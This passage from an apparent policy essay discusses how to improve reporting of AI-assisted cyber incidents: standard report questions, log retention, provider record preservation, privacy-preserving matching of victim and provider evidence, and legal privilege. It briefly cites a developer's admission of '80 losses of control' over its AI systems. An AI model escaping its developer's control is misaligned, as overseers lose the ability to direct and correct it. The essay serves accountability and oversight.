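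The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires substantial harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Many data thefts would not qualify. Congress could fill some of these gaps, but Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill was still pending there in mid-November.

### Better reporting, longer records and matching

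The easiest reform is to add a few standard questions to incident reports. For each of the five claims covered by "AI did it", a form could ask whether investigators found evidence of AI, looked and found none, or did not look. It could also ask what kind of evidence they had and how confident they were. Recording that investigators did not look would keep later readers from counting an unexamined case as an attack without AI.

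The main danger is that victims will guess. An organisation with 72 hours to report a breach may know very little, and ticking a box marked "AI" on a guess could make the statistics wrong. The first report should therefore let victims leave questions about AI unanswered and require answers in a later update.

Keeping logs for longer would help with attacks that are discovered only after the logs needed to investigate them have expired. CISA's proposed rule would require organisations that report an incident to keep relevant logs and forensic records for two years, but not to create records they lack. This would stop them from deleting evidence after they report, but it would not restore logs that expired before anyone noticed the attack.

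Requiring providers to keep every prompt for years would be much more intrusive. Almost all prompts come from people who have attacked nobody, and they can contain medical questions, legal problems and trade secrets. A large store of them would attract thieves. Providers could instead preserve the relevant records when a victim reports an incident. This protects more people's privacy but works only if the victim reports the incident before the provider would normally delete the records.

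A channel for matching records, such as the protocol in *Who Owns This Agent?*, could connect the victim's evidence with the provider's. A public agency could pass the victim's search terms, such as fingerprints of stolen credentials, to the provider, which would not need to learn the victim's name unless there was a match.

The search terms would have to be specific. Suppose a provider has 10 million sessions from the relevant week, and one in 100,000 uninvolved sessions matches a network address that the victim supplies. Searching for that address would flag 100 uninvolved sessions. If the victim also supplies a command and time that only one in 10,000 such sessions would match, and the two details are independent, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.01. Requiring two independent details before anyone reads a session would therefore protect most customers, but some true matches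 would go unread.

Companies may also fear that sharing evidence will expose them to lawsuits. Alston & Bird's advice on privilege reflects this concern, and OpenAI's admission about its 80 losses of control became an allegation in California's complaint. A developer could decide it is safer not to search its records. CIRCIA partly addresses this problem, because submitting a report under that law does not waive legal privilege. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to matching requests and reduce penalties for developers that search and report promptly. They should not give developers complete immunity, since victims would then bear the losses from attacks that the developers could have prevented.
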